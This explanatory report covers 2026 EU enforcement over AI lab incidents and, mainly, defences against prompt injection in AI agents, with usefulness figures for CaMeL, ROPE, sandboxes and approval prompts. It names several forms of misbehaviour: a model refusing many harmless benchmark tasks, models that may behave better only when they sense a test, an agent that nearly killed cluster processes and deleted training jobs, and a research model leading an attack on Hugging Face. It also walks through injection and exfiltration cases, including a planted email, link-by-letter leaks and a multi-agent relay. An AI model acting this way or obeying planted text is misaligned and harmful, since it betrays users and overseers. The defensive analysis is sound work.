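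XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are more aware of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for training: when it added more exercises in good conduct to reinforcement learning, biased reasoning became less common on a separate test. The two explanations could both be true. To separate them, a tester would need a setting that the model fully accepts as real, and such settings are becoming harder to build.

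### The European Commission's inquiries

In the United States, the bills introduced after the break-ins have not become law. The European Union's AI Act already required developers of the largest models to assess the risks those models pose, and the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce that requirement since 2 August.

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the office documents voluntarily. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, named no companies but said the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question is whether developers run their models in environments the models can't escape.

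By December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

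The companies' best defence may be that the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the summer's tests. Stanciuc's report gives the opposing view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test becomes real-world testing once an agent is inside Hugging Face. The companies could answer that the Act means planned trials of a product, not accidents.

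The exemption fits some of the models better than others. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, is a commercial product. If the lawyers are right, the Act would not apply at the stage when models run with the fewest safeguards and testers know least about them. The Commission, if its own reading holds, will have to enforce the rules without discouraging testing. Much of what it knows about these cases comes from reports that the companies chose to publish, and Anthropic found its cases only because it searched for them.

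## What AI agents lose when their access is cut

Testers can shut down a sandbox when an agent misbehaves, but people who use agents at work need them connected to real mail, files and websites. These users can still cut some connections and keep others. Since 2025, researchers and companies have measured how much protection several such cuts give and how much work the agent then fails to do.

### What tools add

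Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview answered 56.8% correctly by reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code, according to an online summary, *Humanity's Last Exam*. The difference is about 200 questions. Copying explains little of it, because the testers blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had taken it from such a source. But with tools, the model could also use up to three million tokens, so part of the gain may come from working longer.

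By this measure, access to tools mattered more than using a model released several months later. The software company Vellum lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%, only 0.3 points above Mythos Preview, both with tools. It lists OpenAI's Astra at 57.2% with tools, about the same as Mythos Preview without them. The test settings may have differed.

An exam understates the value of access because each question already contains most of the information needed to answer it. If a shop owner asks which customers haven't paid, a model without access to the accounts can't answer.

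### How a planted message causes a leak

Suppose an accountant asks her AI assistant to summarise each morning's email and answer routine questions. It can read her whole inbox, including clients' tax returns, and send replies. One morning a stranger sends her an email with a line telling the assistant to forward last year's returns to an outside address.

The model receives the accountant's request and the stranger's message as a single sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably distinguish the accountant's instructions from the stranger's. If it follows the instruction planted in the message, it searches the inbox, attaches the tax returns and sends them. The attacker needs no password, because the assistant uses only permissions the accountant gave it.

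The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traced such leaks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. He listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had found these leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The makers fixed most of them quickly, usually by blocking the way to send information out. They can't do this for users who create the same combination themselves by connecting tools from different sources.

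### Removing one ability

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's account into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work unsupervised. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's so that it also covers attacks that delete files or make payments instead of stealing data.

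Any of the three removals would stop the accountant's leak.

| Ability removed | Why the leak fails | What the accountant loses | A job that fits, from Meta's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading strangers' text | The planted line never reaches the model | Replies to new clients, and anything that needs the open web | A coding agent that reads only material from known authors |
| Private data | The assistant has no tax returns to send | Any reply that depends on a client's file or earlier mail | A research assistant that browses without saved logins |
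| Sending and changing things | The model may obey, but the returns stay where they are | Replies that go out while she does something else | A travel assistant that asks before every booking |

The accountant would probably give up the third ability. Her assistant could still find an old agreement and draft a reply, and she would only have to read it and press send. Meta would also let an agent send mail unattended to trusted recipients. That would save her more time, but a planted message could then make the agent send one client's returns to another.

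An agent can also switch between pairs of abilities within a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens private files. This suits work that divides into research and then writing, but not tasks that require the agent to keep returning to the web.

Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. A safety check stopped it. No attacker was involved, so keeping strangers' text away from the agent would not have helped.

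### Exits that designers overlooked

Designers often find it hard to list every way an agent can send information out. Anthropic allowed Claude's chat app to open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited the links on opened pages. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name to the site by following the links one by one. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the app's page-fetching tool from following links on the pages it fetched, but this also removed an ordinary way of browsing.

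Microsoft let its Copilot Cowork agent send email without approval only if it went to the user's own inbox. Those messages could include images stored on outside websites. When the user opened a message, the request for the image could send private data to an attacker.

In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting that limits outgoing network requests. Text planted by an attacker can still make an answer wrong, but the attacker has fewer ways to get data out. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said that users lose some functionality in this mode and that it is meant for people at elevated risk. Willison liked the design, but inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker.

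### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is designed to let an agent keep all three abilities while controlling how they combine. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to send Bob a document he asked for at a meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

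1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, extract the address and the document's name, fetch the document, send it. This model never sees the notes.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the two items. Planted text can mislead it, but it can't send anything itself.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where each value came from. It marks the address as untrusted because it came from the notes.
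4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that email may go only to trusted recipients. If Bob's address is unknown, it can ask the user.

Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023. DeepMind's researchers noticed that it still let an attacker replace Bob's address with another, and added the tracking and the policy check to prevent this. They conceded that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that users may tire of the questions.

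### Tasks completed with and without CaMeL

AgentDojo, a common test for such defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings, and 35 goals that an attacker pursues through planted text. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of specialised agents, which left the tasks about as hard as before. They then ran five models with and without CaMeL in each agent. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had also worked on CaMeL, so the team had no obvious reason to exaggerate how much CaMeL reduced the agents' usefulness.

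| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks without CaMeL | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% |

Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the setting resembled an attack, and its completion figures leave those tasks out. That leaves only 45 tasks, and Fable 5 completed three fewer of them with its access cut, a difference that could be due to chance.

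In this test, CaMeL reduced task completion most for the models that were most vulnerable to attack without it. With GPT-4.1, it stopped nearly all the attacks but halved the number of completed tasks. GPT-5.5 lost 13 of its 84 completed tasks and gained no measurable security, since no attack had worked even without CaMeL.

CaMeL can still be useful for GPT-5.5, because AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, while real attackers change their wording until something works. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that one filter stopped every standard attack on the older GPT-4o-mini but let 28% through once the attacks adapted to it. CaMeL does not depend on recognising an attack, because its planner never reads the planted text. In exchange for the 13 lost tasks, it can protect GPT-5.5 against attacks that AgentDojo does not contain.

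The loss in usefulness does not shrink steadily as models improve. On a second test, on industrial equipment maintenance, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 5 percentage points and Fable 5's by about 21. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures measure only the loss from planning in advance. A policy on recipients would block or delay more actions, but without one, planted text could still change an address the plan uses.

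Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can fetch it, but an agent using CaMeL can take only the steps the planner foresaw. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned the nearest match, and the agent above it continued as if this were the data requested.

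Agents working in a team can also mistake data from one another for the user's instructions. In one experiment, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing the job applicants in a database, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent and the agent that searched the database both kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from the user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. No attack then succeeded on any model, but the number of tasks GPT-5.5 completed fell by another seven.

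### Defences that let the agent change its plan

*AutoDojo* compares ten defences on five models. CaMeL protected best overall but caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models. Another defence, DRIFT, which checks an agent's actions against steps it infers from the user's request, reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user left open. Some requests name the action and every detail, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as "pay the bill in this file". The most open requests leave even the action to outside text, as when a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases for the most open requests, compared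 with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds.

DRIFT and a similar defence, Progent, kept the success rate of attacks on the most open-ended requests to 11% or less, largely because they often allowed the agent only to read. This protects the user, but an agent that can only read can't complete the tasks on a to-do list.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that lets an agent choose its steps as it works, and checks only where sensitive values, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. Before work starts, a model determines from the user's request which sources may supply those values. If the user says to follow Alice's email, the check accepts an account number sent from Alice's authenticated address but rejects one in a message that only claims to be from her.

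They tested it on AgentDyn, which has more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| ROPE | 36.7% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% |
| Progent | 6.7% |

ROPE reduced successful attacks from 49.6% to 0.3% and kept almost four-fifths of the completed tasks. Progent had lowered task completion by at most 7 points on AgentDojo but lowered it by 40 here, so a defence that has little effect on an agent's usefulness in well-defined tasks can greatly reduce it in open ones. The ROPE figures come from its designers, and GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. The check would also accept a bad value from Alice's account if someone had broken into it, and it does not stop planted text from misleading the user through the agent's written answer.

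### Asking a person to approve each action

CaMeL and the rule of two both fall back on human approval in doubtful cases. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for approval before each file change and most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this meant users could not start a large task and walk away. The reviewer's time then limits how much a faster machine can add, as Gwern argued about tools and agents.

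The reviews did not catch much either. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of requests. Most of those were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Stronger evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding session and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

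The testers weren't working on their own projects, so developers with real data at stake may be more careful. That difference is less likely to explain the decline during a session, which would be expected if people stop reading after dozens of similar questions. Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users who reject a plan may want a different approach, but they have evidently read it.

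Many users were already avoiding the permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely. If a safeguard annoys people so much that they turn it off, it protects them less than a milder one they would leave on.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most Claude Code plans. A classifier reviews each action, lets routine ones proceed and blocks those that look destructive or reach outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in a study. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

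Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, so no success in 72 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of about 4%. Much of this resistance also comes from the models themselves, since only 0.09% of attacks worked on recent Claude models with permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards.

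Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant questions but noted that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He doubted that any classifier could catch a harmful software package that a project's instructions present as a normal part of testing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### A sandbox that reduces interruptions

Cutting an agent's access can also make it more useful. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox for Claude Code in which commands can change files only in the project's folder and reach only approved websites. Because little can go wrong within these limits, Claude can run commands there without asking for permission. In Anthropic's own use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%.

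At that rate, a session that would have produced 100 requests produces 16. The user saves time and may judge the remaining requests better, since the testers in the later study did worst after 50 requests. The agent loses very little, because most programming work needs only one folder and a few predictable websites, and it can still ask for access to anything else.

The sandbox must limit both network and file access. An agent with an open network could send out any secret file it can read, and one that can alter system files could remove the network limit. In the version that runs on Anthropic's servers, the passwords for the user's code repository stay outside the sandbox, and a separate program adds them only after checking what Claude wants to upload.

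Even so, Anthropic warns that any permitted connection can leak data the agent can read, and that the agent can still damage the project it is working on. In January 2026 researchers at Prompt Armor showed how such a leak could happen in Claude Cowork, a related product for office work. Its list of approved sites included Anthropic's own servers, so planted text could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account there. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that failures along permitted routes led the company to revise its designs. Anthropic still favours fixed limits on files and networks over relying only on permission requests or the model's own judgement.

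### Which work tolerates narrow access

Narrow access suits tasks for which someone can gather the materials beforehand. A programmer can put a project into one folder, and a lawyer can hand over the fifty contracts to be compared. It also suits precise requests, because a defence can check an action more easily when the user has named the recipient and the amount. Companies can give an agent wide powers over their own systems if it reads only what their staff have written, though they still need protection against its mistakes.

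An AI agent is much harder to confine when it handles email than when it writes code. Most of a programmer's secrets are outside the project folder, so restricting the agent to that folder protects them. An inbox holds tax returns alongside messages from strangers, and the agent often needs both to write one reply.

Narrow access also works badly when each step depends on what the last one revealed. An engineer tracing a fault can't list in advance which records the agent will need, and a traveller whose flight is cancelled wants the agent to search, compare and rebook before the seats are gone. Meta names background work as another difficult case, because nobody is there to approve anything. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who openly accept this loss. Their designs protect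 agents by preventing them from "solving arbitrary tasks", although many buyers want a general assistant that can do this.

Some of these jobs can be split between agents. For a trip, one agent could search the web and shortlist hotels without access to private data, and a second, with the traveller's calendar and payment card, could make the booking. But the shortlist comes from the open web and may contain planted text, as the applicant database did. The first agent should therefore pass on only hotel names and prices in a fixed format, and the second should look up each hotel in a trusted directory. The agents then couldn't book a small guesthouse that isn't in the directory.
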